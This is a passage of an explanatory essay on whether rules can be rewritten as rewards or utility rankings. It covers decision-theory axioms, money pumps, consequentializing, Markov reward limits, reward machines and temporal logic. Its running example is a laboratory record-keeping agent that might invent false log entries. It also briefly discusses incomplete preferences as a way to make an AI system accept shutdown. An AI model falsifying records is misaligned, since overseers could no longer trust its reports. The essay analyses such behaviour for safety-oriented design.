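| Axiom | Rules that break it | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Duties that can't be compared | Accuracy favours naming the technician who opened the freezer, privacy favours leaving the name out, and the designer neither ranks these duties nor considers them equal |
| Transitivity | Rules whose verdicts run in a circle | Use the newer of two readings unless the older is more than one degree more accurate |
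| Independence | Limits on expected violations | Close as many logs as possible, with at most 0.5 false entries expected |
| Continuity | Limits on expected violations; absolute prohibitions | Never accept any risk of a false entry |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Rules under which one step reverses the ranking of later ones | Close the log, except after an invented reading |

The rule about newer readings can rank sensors in a cycle. Suppose three sensors, from newest to oldest, are off by 1.6, 0.8 and 0 degrees. The rule ranks the newest above the middle one and the middle one above the oldest, because each pair differs in accuracy by only 0.8 degrees. But it ranks the oldest above the newest, because they differ by 1.6 degrees. A designer who tested the rule on only two sensors at a time would not notice the problem.

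A limit on expected violations breaks independence because chance can bring a forbidden act within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 expected false entries. Falsifying closes one log but makes one false entry, so the rule ranks stopping higher. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out its choice or stops. Choosing to falsify now gives an expected 0.5 false entries, which is within the limit, and closes an expected half a log, while choosing to stop closes none. The rule now ranks falsifying higher, although both options were combined with the same chance of stopping.

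The same limit violates continuity. The coin toss that can lead to falsifying is better than stopping, and stopping is better than falsifying for certain. Continuity therefore requires some mix of the coin toss and certain falsifying to be exactly as good as stopping. No such mix exists, because the coin toss already carries the highest chance of falsifying that the limit allows, and any higher chance makes the gamble worse than stopping. Bowling and colleagues make both points about constrained decision processes, in which an agent maximises one expected return while keeping others above set thresholds.

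An absolute prohibition violates continuity even more clearly. Under the earlier reward with a penalty of 15, checking returns 9, stopping returns 0 and falsifying returns −5. A gamble between checking and falsifying is as good as stopping when the probability of checking is 5/14, or about 36%, so an agent with this reward would accept up to a 64% risk of a false entry rather than stop. With a penalty of 1,000, it would still accept a risk of about 0.9%. Every finite penalty makes some risk acceptable, so none can reproduce a prohibition that allows no risk. In 1953 Melvin Hausner dropped continuity and obtained utilities with several components. These allow lexicographic utility, which is a list of scores compared in order.

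### Why accept the axioms?

When a rule breaks an axiom, either the conversion or the rule is inadequate. Defenders of the axioms blame the rule, and their main evidence is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with an academic who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, which is less prestigious and pays only slightly more. For the same reason, the academic prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But the academic prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays so much more. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each exchange and moves the academic from full to assistant to associate and back to full professor, which leaves the academic with the original offer and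 $60 less.

An academic who foresaw all this would refuse the second trade and keep the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works even against an agent with foresight. The dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation.

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Exchange it for the associate post.
3. Exchange it for the assistant post.

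The academic reasons backwards from the third offer, where they would take the assistant post. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the assistant post, so the academic would accept the associate post instead. Refusing the first offer would then lead to the associate post, and the academic would rather pay $20 to remain a full professor. Refusing all three offers would have secured the same professorship for free.

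This is good evidence against rules with cyclic verdicts, provided the outcomes are fixed. The academic could object that "a professorship I paid for when I could have had it free" is a different outcome from a professorship minus $20. Gustafsson replies that any series of choices would be rational if there were no limit on such distinctions, and holds that two outcomes differ only if it can be rational to care about the difference. The honest record-keeper can still distinguish a true reading from an invented one that happens to match, because there is good reason to care about that difference.

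The argument concerns rationality, and Gustafsson doesn't suggest that agents are likely to meet such a dean. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an argument that is almost a money pump for continuity. An absolute prohibition breaks continuity, so the case for giving one up is weaker than the case for giving up a cyclic rule.

### The dispute over completeness

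In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that even completeness lacks this support. He examines the theorems that many AI safety writers cite to claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, and finds that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they need further assumptions, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

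Thornley distinguishes having no preference because two things are equally good from having no preference because they can't be compared. Completeness rules out the second. Slightly improving one option reveals the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if it gains a dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

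The money pump for completeness starts with an agent that has the egg. It can keep the egg or move on to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. None of its preferences stop it from moving on or from then taking the egg minus a dollar. If it does both, it ends up with something worse than it had. But it doesn't have to do both, and Thornley proposes a policy that prevents this, which is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. An agent that follows this policy takes the album once it has given up the egg.

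Thornley shows that an agent with this policy never has to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. Such an agent gives up an option only if a later option is no worse, so the policy always leaves it an option to choose. The academic with cyclic preferences could use the policy to escape the dean, but would have to refuse the assistant post at the last offer despite preferring to accept it.

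Gustafsson answers that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has turned down. If so, the agent may take the egg minus a dollar at the second choice, and Gustafsson uses this to build a money pump that does force a loss. Thornley replies that even if rationality requires this, it doesn't follow that advanced AI systems will choose that way when a simple policy protects them. The assumption is also hard to use against rule-followers, because many ordinary rules, such as the duty to keep a promise, depend on what the agent did earlier.

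Some commenters on Thornley's post thought the title was wrong, since the theorems exist and concern coherence in a looser sense. One compared the title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem has assumptions. Thornley replied that on any definition, either the claim about dominated strategies is false or it doesn't support the conclusion about AI. Another commenter pointed out that the policy uses memory, and that a sheep can't turn down a wolf's offer to eat it.

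Charlie Steiner made a more serious objection. An agent that sticks to its past choices will eventually look from outside as if it has complete preferences. Another commenter added that decision theory only describes behaviour, so nothing else matters. Thornley replied that behaviour can't be assessed until someone says what the preferences are about. An agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. Once someone has specified what the agent's preferences are about, an observer can see that they have gaps. Steiner's complete ranking is always available if outcomes can include the agent's history, but Shah's construction showed that we learn little from such a ranking.

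John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with incomplete preferences do play dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems to the contrary, in defence of Thornley's proposal to use such preferences to make an AI system willing to shut down. Whether an agent plays dominated strategies depends largely on how it chooses when it prefers neither option. Wentworth had earlier suggested that it trade only for things it strictly prefers. An agent that follows this rule never pays a dollar to get its own egg back, but it can miss a gain. Because it doesn't strictly prefer the album to the egg, it refuses to swap them, and so never receives the offer to swap the album for the egg and an extra dollar.

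## The view that rewriting keeps the verdicts and loses the reasons

Some critics accept that a rule and a ranking of outcomes can give the same verdict on every act, but think that replacing one with the other loses the reasons for those verdicts. For example, a rule against false log entries might rest on a duty to the people who read the log. The converted objective forbids a false entry because some other outcome ranks higher, and that reason doesn't include the duty to readers.

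How much this matters depends on why someone wants the conversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three projects.

- The earnest project, a name that comes from Sergio Tenenbaum, looks for a better moral theory. Its supporters find it compelling that one may always bring about the best outcome. They dislike many of utilitarianism's verdicts, so they look for a ranking that avoids them.
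- The notational project tries to show that the two kinds of theory differ only in wording, as Dreier argues.
- The pragmatic project uses the converted theory as a tool for calculation, as Lazar does, and doesn't ask anyone to believe it.

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder points out that the first two projects are incompatible. An earnest converter needs the new theory to be more convincing than the old one, so the two must be different theories, and Dreier denies that they are. If "best" only means "most worthy of choice", then the claim that one may choose the best is true by definition and can't count in favour of any theory.

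### Objections to the earnest project

Robert Nozick complained in 1974 that such conversions are gimmicky. The complaint fits the Footian Procedure well. If someone asks why falsifying ranks below stopping, the only answer is that the rule forbids falsifying. Notational converters can accept the complaint because they think every way of writing a theory is an arbitrary choice of notation, and pragmatic converters can accept it because they don't believe the converted theory anyway. Earnest converters need an answer, and Portmore responds by using a different method, the Coherentist Procedure.

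1. Hold fixed the principle that one act is morally better than another exactly when its outcome ranks higher.
2. Read "ranks higher" as "the agent ought to prefer it". People already have opinions about what someone ought to prefer, and these don't all come from the rule.
3. Compare these opinions with opinions about which acts are right, and revise both until they fit together and fit everything else one believes.

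Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two groups, and the smaller one includes my child. I ought to prefer that the rescuer saves the smaller group, even if the rescuer ought to save the larger. My judgement about what to prefer is therefore separate from my judgement about what the rescuer should do. The two kinds of judgement can also conflict. A theory might imply that a parent should hand a daughter over to the police, even though the parent ought to prefer that this doesn't happen. We must then reject one of these judgements, and it may be the theory's verdict.

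The Coherentist Procedure therefore avoids the charge of gimmickry by giving up the guarantee that the verdicts match. Earnest converters want a better theory rather than a copy, so they can accept this, and Brown's proof that some rules don't convert needn't trouble them. The proof is a problem for the other two projects, and for a developer who wants a reward to reproduce a rule, because they all need the verdicts to match.

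A second objection is that the converted theory gets the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking a promise is wrong. Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, adds that a ranking derived from verdicts can be an "explanatory fifth wheel". The agent should bring about the top-ranked outcome, but the ranking doesn't explain why. Hurley distinguishes this from the point that people may have to know which act is wrong before they can rank the outcomes. The order in which people learn things can differ from the order of explanation, as when they learn of a fire from its smoke, although the fire explains the smoke.

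Earnest converters reply that their critics have the order of explanation backwards. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that every intentional act has some aim, even if only to perform the act itself, as when someone runs for the sake of running. If so, reasons for acting plausibly come from reasons for wanting the world to go one way rather than another. Regret offers further support. Someone who breaks a small promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, which suggests that keeping promises is one of the ends people ought to have. Portmore argues that such ends are enough to yield every plausible verdict, so a theory that includes them doesn't need separate prohibitions.

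In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) uses this picture of action to argue against the earnest project. If acting is just producing an outcome, only a bad outcome could make an act wrong, and this is what makes consequentialism compelling. But killing one person to save five has the best effects available, so an earnest converter who wants to forbid it has to say that the killing is bad in itself. Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people vanish at will. In one case, the villain makes one person vanish to stop five others from vanishing. In the other, all six are about to vanish, and the villain can save either the five or the one and chooses the five. One person vanishes and five remain in both cases, so the effects are identical. If the first act is worse, something other than its effects must make it worse.

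A converter could answer that only the first outcome contains a killing. Muñoz replies that this is true only if the two acts already differ. Anyone who accepts such a difference can't dismiss reasons based on the existing situation, such as a promise already made or a right someone has. Similarly, an invented reading in the freezer log that happens to match the true one leaves the same number as an honest entry, but only the honest entry is based on what the sensor showed.

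S. Andrew Schroeder's own, more modest objection to the earnest project is that conversion may gain one attractive idea but lose another. A contractualist, who thinks that right acts are those that people could agree on, may find that idea more compelling than the idea of bringing about the best outcome. Schroeder doubts that argument can settle such a disagreement. Some ideas also fit badly into any ranking of outcomes. Frances Kamm bases prohibitions on the inviolability of persons, a status that no act can change, because even a murder victim was someone nobody was permitted to kill. A ranking can count violations, but agents can't increase or reduce inviolability itself.

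### The victim's value and the agent's clean hands

Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. An earnest converter says that killing the sixth is wrong because you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill. Christopher Howard (not the Nathan Howard discussed earlier) calls this self-indulgent because it explains the prohibition by your wish to avoid doing the killing yourself. He thinks the explanation should be that the sixth person has a kind of value that makes it wrong to use them merely as a means.

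Portmore answers with a theory called Kantsequentialism, which reaches the ranking through the victim's value.

1. Persons are ends in themselves, so everyone owes them respect.
2. Respect requires each agent to adopt the end of not treating anyone as a mere means, and generally to put this end before others.
3. You therefore ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill the sixth person.
4. That outcome ranks higher, so killing is wrong.

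Howard infers that if the reason comes from the victim's value, it can't come from a preference between outcomes. Portmore calls this inference fallacious, because the victim's value can explain the preference, which can then give the reason.

Another of Portmore's cases separates this explanation from a concern for clean hands. You have given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given Vladimir and Vasily one dose each, which is enough to kill. You then receive the only antidote, which can neutralise two doses. If clean hands mattered most, you should save Valentino so that you don't become a murderer. Kantsequentialism can imply that you should save Vladimir and Vasily instead. You have already treated Valentino as a mere means and can't undo it. You can still affect how many people die and how many murders you will have committed, and Kantsequentialism can put preventing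 deaths first.

This is a good reply to Howard, but the priority in step 2 isn't absolute, so Kantsequentialism permits one murder if it is the only way to prevent, say, hundreds of others. Portmore accepts this and rejects Kant's claim that persons have a worth nothing can outweigh. The reply also works only because of the first two steps, which Portmore supplies and the finished ranking doesn't contain. Someone who cared only about keeping their own hands clean could rank the outcomes in the mafia case in exactly the same way.

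Hurley's *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* lists Tenenbaum among the critics who think that conversion distorts or impoverishes explanations, and goes further by denying that the verdicts match. A decent customer and a vicious gangster both pay for their coffee, but only the customer pays for the right reasons. For Aristotle and Kant, whether someone acts rightly depends partly on their reasons. A ranking of outcomes that leaves those reasons out misses some of the original theory's verdicts, while one that includes them, Hurley argues, merely reproduces the original theory. A record-keeper that enters true readings only because software checks them is like the gangster. A designer who wants it to enter them for the right reasons can't specify this with a ranking that considers only the entries.

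### Objections to the notational project

Theories that explain the same verdicts differently seem to be different theories, not one theory in two notations. Dreier defends treating them as one theory by arguing that people have no idea of a good outcome apart from their idea of what to choose. S. Andrew Schroeder answers with a simple theory from Nozick, on which agents should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and more for one being can make up for less for another, whereas the prohibition only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has good reason to call the happiness "good" and to treat the prohibition as a separate limit on pursuing it.

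Frank Jackson's two-arms case, described earlier, is an objection only to the notational project. Two groups of theorists rank the case's outcomes identically but disagree about whether the person should raise the left arm, given that the right arm won't go up too.

Actualists compare what would actually happen. Raising the left arm would lead to the dreadful result and raising neither would be fine, so they say the person should not raise the left arm. Possibilists start from the best thing the person could do, which is to raise both arms. Since this includes raising the left arm, they say the person should raise it. Dreier could insist that one side must secretly rank the outcomes differently, but Nair argues that this would attribute a very implausible ranking to that side.

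A reward function does not settle the same question either. Suppose the record-keeper has to unlock the log before entering a reading. It could then enter the true reading, but under its present policy it will invent one. As before, the reward is 10 for closing the log and −15 for a false entry, and the discount factor is 0.9.

- If the present policy continues, unlocking returns 0.9 × (10 − 15) = −4.5.
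- If the agent does the best it can from then on, unlocking returns 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- Leaving the log locked returns 0.

Reinforcement learning uses both ways of valuing an act. Someone has to choose one of them before the reward determines whether the record-keeper should unlock the log.

### The costs of a useful tool

Pragmatic converters admit that reasons get lost. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who modelled duties and virtues with decision theory, say that their models misrepresent or obscure the justifications. S. Andrew Schroeder worries that the form of a model also influences the decisions people make with it. For example, health economists often compare treatments by the total health they produce. This simplest model ignores how fairly that health is distributed, although economists could add fairness and many think they should. In 1996 Christopher Murray proposed adjusting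 one standard measure for ethical values only where people broadly agreed. He cited much evidence that most people care about distribution, but left distribution out of the measure because the evidence on the details conflicted.

A single ranking can also hide differences between wrong acts. A doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes may act wrongly and still produce a better result than any permitted act. In a converted ranking, this act ranks at best just below the least good permitted act. Giving slightly too little to charity gets the same rank, although the two wrongs seem very different and may call for different responses. Schroeder doesn't conclude that anyone should abandon such models, and finds Lazar's use of conversion for one limited purpose more promising than its use as an all-purpose tool.

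### Rules as cheap approximations

The critics so far assume that a rule's reason is something other than good outcomes. Jan Kulveit disagrees in *Deontology and virtue ethics as “effective theories” of consequentialist ethics*. In physics, an effective theory is an approximate model that leaves out whatever doesn't matter for the problem. For example, anyone aiming a gun with a pocket calculator should use Newton's mechanics, because a calculation from quantum theory would fail. Kulveit sees rules as approximating consequentialism in the same way. The consequences of a single act are hard to predict and check, but those of following a rule many times are easier. A rule also removes options that usually turn out badly, so the agent doesn't have to evaluate each one.

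When a calculation favours breaking a sensible rule, the calculation is often wrong. The agent may not have looked far enough ahead, or may have compared only a few of its options. Kulveit gives the example of people who were alarmed by AI progress and suggested extreme measures, such as sabotaging the work of others. These measures look like bad bets after more thought about how others would respond.

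This effect can be strong. Suppose a false entry would have the best consequences in 1 case out of 100, and the record-keeper judges each case correctly 95% of the time. In 10,000 cases, it makes 95 false entries that are justified and 495 that are not, so about 84% of its false entries are mistakes. If it were correct 99.9% of the time, it would make about 110 false entries, and only about 10 would be mistakes. The case for the rule therefore weakens as agents get better at predicting consequences, but an agent that overestimates its own accuracy will drop the rule too early.

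On this view, a conversion that restores the full calculation recovers the rule's reason, but it gives up the ease of following the rule, the chance to check the rule's effects over many uses, and the protection against the agent's errors. A conversion by the Footian Procedure keeps these advantages, but only because the agent still consults the rule to learn which outcome ranks highest.

Kulveit doesn't think rules are the whole answer, since every approach either has serious limits or is too hard to compute. For example, a car owner who doesn't know what is causing a strange noise can't tell the mechanic which steps to take. The goal "remove the noise" is no better, because a reckless mechanic could achieve it by taking out the part of the brake that makes the noise. The owner's best option is to find a careful mechanic.

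### When a rule's reason changes what an agent does

If two objectives agreed in every possible case, engineers could ignore the reasons behind them, because the system would behave the same way under either. But a designer writes a rule with a limited number of cases in mind. The reason for the rule makes a practical difference only if it determines the verdict in cases the designer didn't consider.

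The faulty data-entry routine described earlier is one such case. The record-keeper can make one false entry now or five later. Portmore discusses a similar choice. Joe has promised to help three people move house, and he can keep either his promise to Mark or his promises to Bill and Frank. Most people think Joe should break his promise to Mark to keep the other two, but not so that someone else can keep two promises. Portmore explains this by Joe's special responsibility for his own promises. If the reason were instead that each person is inviolable, Joe would have to keep his promise to Mark in both cases. Similarly, one false entry is better than five if the rule against false records rests on the record-keeper's responsibility for its own entries, but the record-keeper should refuse to make even one if the rule rests on each reader's right to a true entry.

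Reasons also matter when beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two theories that both tell people to maximise happiness, one because this has the best outcome and the other because a perfectly good God wills it. The theories agree about every act until someone becomes convinced that God wills cruelty. If that person holds the second theory, they must then accept that cruelty is right, while the first theory's verdicts stay the same.

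Suppose a software update lets the record-keeper fill a gap with an estimate based on the readings before and after it. The designer never considered estimates. If the rule exists so that readers know what the sensor showed, the record-keeper may enter an estimate only if it labels it as one. If the rule exists so that staff can discard spoiled samples, an accurate estimate may be acceptable without a label, and an inaccurate one is dangerous even with a label. A ranking that contains only the designer's earlier verdicts on checking, stopping and falsifying doesn't cover the estimate until someone decides whether it counts as a false record. Experiments would be needed to find out whether trained models use the reasons for a rule to extend it to new cases.

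## Can a reward for single steps express rules about the past or about what is possible?

A Markov reward scores each step by itself, so it treats identical steps alike even when different events led up to them. The Markov Reward Theorem, described earlier, states which preferences such a reward can represent. Abel and colleagues looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express, and considered three forms a task could take:

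- a set of acceptable policies
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty"

For each form, there is at least one task and environment for which no Markov reward works. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that each policy picks one action in each state.

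### A rule that links two choices

The simplest example has two states and two actions. The record-keeper takes a reading every morning and every evening, each time with sensor A or sensor B. Evening follows morning whichever sensor it chooses. The designer's rule requires different sensors for the two readings, so that one faulty sensor can't spoil both. The policies AB (A in the morning, B in the evening) and BA are acceptable, while AA and BB are not.

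Let m be the reward for a morning choice and e the reward for an evening choice. Let w and v be how much mornings and evenings count after discounting. These weights are the same for every policy because the record-keeper's actions don't affect what happens next.

- J(AB) = w·m(A) + v·e(B)
- J(BA) = w·m(B) + v·e(A)
- J(AA) = w·m(A) + v·e(A)
- J(BB) = w·m(B) + v·e(B)

The returns of the two acceptable policies, AB and BA, add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, AA and BB. If AB and BA each had a higher return than both AA and BB, their total would have to be larger, so no Markov reward can express the rule. This holds even if acceptable policies are allowed to earn different returns.

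A designer could settle for making one acceptable policy earn the most, for example with a reward of 1 for A in the morning and 1 for B in the evening. Over one day, AB then earns 2, AA and BB earn 1, and BA earns 0. The agent follows the rule until sensor B goes out of service in the evenings. It can then choose only between AA and BA, and AA earns more but breaks the rule.

Changing the discount factor or the transitions between states doesn't help either. In any decision process, an agent can improve a policy that isn't the best by changing its action in a single state. Changing BA in one state produces AA or BB, so if AB is the best policy and BA is not, one of these unacceptable policies must do at least as well as BA. If AB and BA are both best, either sensor is a best choice at either time, so all four policies tie.

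Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the rule is "always move in the same direction". They also describe a simpler failure, in which two policies always have the same return because they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. For example, if the sensor never fails in the environment, no reward can express a designer's preference about what the record-keeper would do if it failed.

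### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also provide a test that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

1. For each policy, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less.
2. Write its return as these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards and added up.
3. Turn each requirement that one policy beat another into an inequality between two such sums.
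4. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, to find the rewards that satisfy the inequalities by the widest margin. If the widest possible margin is zero, no reward exists.

For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

The test runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. However, the input includes the list of policies, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The test also works only if rewards can take any value. If rewards must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward exists for a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any algorithm to solve every case efficiently.

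To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues applied the test to random sets of acceptable policies. Most of their environments had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. Rewards could express more sets under the loose reading than under the strict one. They could express fewer when the sets contained more policies, or when those policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

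These results show that failures also occur outside contrived examples, but random sets may not resemble the rules people write. "Never falsify a record" permits or forbids acts in each state separately, so the copying reward described earlier always matches it. Rules are difficult when they link choices in different states, as the sensor rule does.

Another experiment used the grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The researchers chose two acceptable policies that were extremely cautious near the fire, and the test produced a reward for them. With this reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly reached one of the two policies over 50 runs of 250 attempts each. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had an advantage because its designers already knew which policies they wanted.

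### Adding memory

The sensor rule becomes easy to express if the evening state includes which sensor the agent used that morning. "Evening after A" and "evening after B" are then different states, and a reward of 1 for switching sensors makes AB and BA equally good, and both better than AA and BB.

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) developed a general way to add such memory. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, each with its own reward function, and moves between them when certain events occur. Their example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations.

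1. The machine starts in the state "no coffee".
2. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to "has coffee".
3. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns 1 and the task ends.
4. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the task ends without a reward.

The robot earns 1 for entering the office with coffee and nothing for entering without it, although it makes the same movement both times. The reward depends on history if the state is only the robot's location, but it is Markov if the state also includes the machine's internal state. Standard learning algorithms therefore work with the combined state, provided the agent can see the machine's internal state.

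A machine with two internal states can express the earlier rule "close the log, except after an invented reading". The reward for closing the log is 10 while the machine is in the state "all readings true" and -10 once it is in the state "some reading invented".

Remembering the past requires a larger set of states. Each yes-or-no fact that the machine tracks can double the number of states, so 20 facts can multiply it by 2²⁰, or about one million. The increase depends more on the rule than on the length of the history, so two rules about the same log of 24 readings can require different numbers of states.

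| What the reward depends on | Internal states needed |
|---|---|
| Whether any reading was invented | 2 |
| How many readings were invented | 25 |
| Which readings were invented | 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million |

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. Toro Icarte and colleagues also make learning more efficient by letting the agent read the machine, so that it can work out from one experience what reward it would have received if the machine had been in a different internal state. But memory doesn't help with events that the training program can't detect.

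A finite machine can't count without limit. It can express "no more than three false entries this year", but not "make as many corrections as there were errors" if there is no maximum number of errors. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, a memory of unlimited size in which the machine can read only the latest item. In their example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes it when the agent reverses that move on the way out.

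The agent may need very little of the information in the stack. With four directions and up to ten moves, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks, but an agent that sees only the top item has to distinguish only five cases: the four directions and an empty stack. That is enough in the maze, because the top item determines the next move. Varricchione and colleagues compare their machines with an earlier design that uses counters. With two counters, that design can express any pattern a computer program could recognise, but a policy for it has to cover every combination of counter values.

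Other recent designs relax different limits of ordinary reward machines. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds counting and conditions with variables, which could express a rule such as "whoever opens a freezer must close it". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) discusses first-order reward machines, whose conditions can cover sets of objects, such as all the freezers in a building. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* allows noisy rewards, which ordinary reward machines can't represent.

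### Temporal logic and its rivals

Designers can also state rules about time directly in linear temporal logic. It uses "and", "or", "not" and "if" to combine statements about single steps, and adds four operators.

| Operator | Meaning | Laboratory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always | True at every step | Always: no falsifying |
| Eventually | True at some step | Eventually: the log is closed |
| Next | True at the following step | Always: if the sensor fails, next alert a technician |
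| Until | One thing stays true until another becomes true, which must happen | The log stays open until every reading is in |

A formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory, and a policy's score is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. Defining this score does not guarantee that an agent can learn from it. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines reward machines with signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to continuous time.

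Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for specifying objectives, including Markov rewards, reward machines and linear temporal logic. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first formalism can express every ordering of policies that the second can, in every environment. None of the practical formalisms can express everything the others can. Each of the five below can express an ordering that the other four can't.

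| Formalism | How it scores a policy | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Discounted rewards that can depend on past events | Earn 10 for closing the log, but only if no reading was invented |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | Never falsify, and eventually close the log |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Keep as many freezers as possible working in the long run |
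| Regularised reinforcement learning | A Markov reward, adjusted for how the policy divides its choices among actions | Inspect the freezers in an unpredictable order |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A function of the expected return | Close the log with a probability of at least 0.95, with no credit for more |

A single temporal logic formula can't strictly rank three policies when nothing is random, because each policy makes the formula either true or false. In the freezer log example, "never falsify, and eventually close the log" gives checking a score of 1 and gives both stopping and falsifying a score of 0. A single formula therefore can't express the designer's ranking of checking first, stopping second and falsifying last.

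A tiny change in a policy can cause a large change in its temporal logic score. In a run without end, an agent with a 0.1% chance of falsifying at each step will almost certainly falsify eventually, so it scores 0 for "never falsify", while an agent that never falsifies scores 1. With a reward of −1 for each false entry and a discount factor of 0.9, the two agents' returns differ by only 0.01. Returns from reward machines always change smoothly in this way, so they can't reproduce the jump from 0 to 1. Limit averages can jump too, but they aren't affected by anything that happens only early in a run.

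The last formalism in the table can express a probability threshold, such as requiring an honestly closed log with probability at least 0.95 and giving no credit for more. Scores for individual trajectories can't express this, because if an honestly closed log scores higher, raising its probability from 0.95 to 0.99 always raises the expected score. Any ordering of lotteries over finitely many trajectories that such scores can't express violates continuity or independence, two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Subramani and colleagues therefore ask whether someone who accepts the axioms gains much from more expressive formalisms.

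A formalism that can express a task may also be impractical to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that this is true in general of all the most expressive ones. One of their proofs encodes an infinite trajectory in a single number and then decodes it, which a computer with finite precision can't do. Their comparison also covers only policies that respond to the current state, whereas following a rule about the past often requires memory. Some results change when policies can depend on history. For example, a score based on how often each step occurs ranks near the top of their comparison, but it can't distinguish all the histories that a reward machine can.

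Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list eleven formalisms and mark eight, including average reward, as more expressive than Markov rewards. For orderings of policies, "differently expressive" would be a more accurate label for average reward, because Subramani and colleagues prove that Markov rewards can express some orderings that average reward can't.

### Rules about what is possible

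Some rules concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does so. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever returning.

For the record-keeper, a similar rule is "never change a log in a way that you couldn't undo". Suppose tidying a log overwrites the original readings. One laboratory keeps backups, so the agent could restore the originals, but another has no backups and the restore command does nothing. The state description covers only the contents of the log, so it is the same in both laboratories.

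Suppose one policy tidies the log and never uses the restore command, while another leaves the log alone. Each policy produces the same trajectory in both laboratories, so any fixed reward gives it the same return in both. But the designer prefers tidying where there is a backup and leaving the log alone where there isn't, and no fixed reward can match both preferences. Adding memory doesn't help, because the histories are also identical. Linear temporal logic doesn't help either, because it describes only what happens. Skalse and Abate note that a related language, computation tree logic, can express many rules about what could happen.

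They represent a modal task as a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can replace it. In the laboratory without backups, for example, the designer could penalise tidying. They prove that no single ordinary reward works in every environment unless the modal task is "vacuous", which they define as a task for which such a reward exists. The theorem therefore does not show which real rules are vacuous. The example of the two laboratories shows that the rule about undoing changes is not vacuous.

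Skalse and Abate argue that a separate reward for each environment isn't good enough. To write one for their main example, the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return to the start. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work without such knowledge.

Abel and colleagues prove a related result for ordinary tasks. They show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. In their example, two actions swap effects between the environments. The proof covers only rewards that depend only on the state, and a reward for the correct actions would work in both environments. The rule about undoing changes is harder to express as a reward because the correct action depends on the environment.

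Designers have good reasons to want modal rules, which concern what is possible. A simulation used to train an agent may underestimate real-world dangers. Telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for such errors that a rule against unsafe states alone does not provide. Some algorithms for limiting an agent's side effects already handle certain modal tasks.

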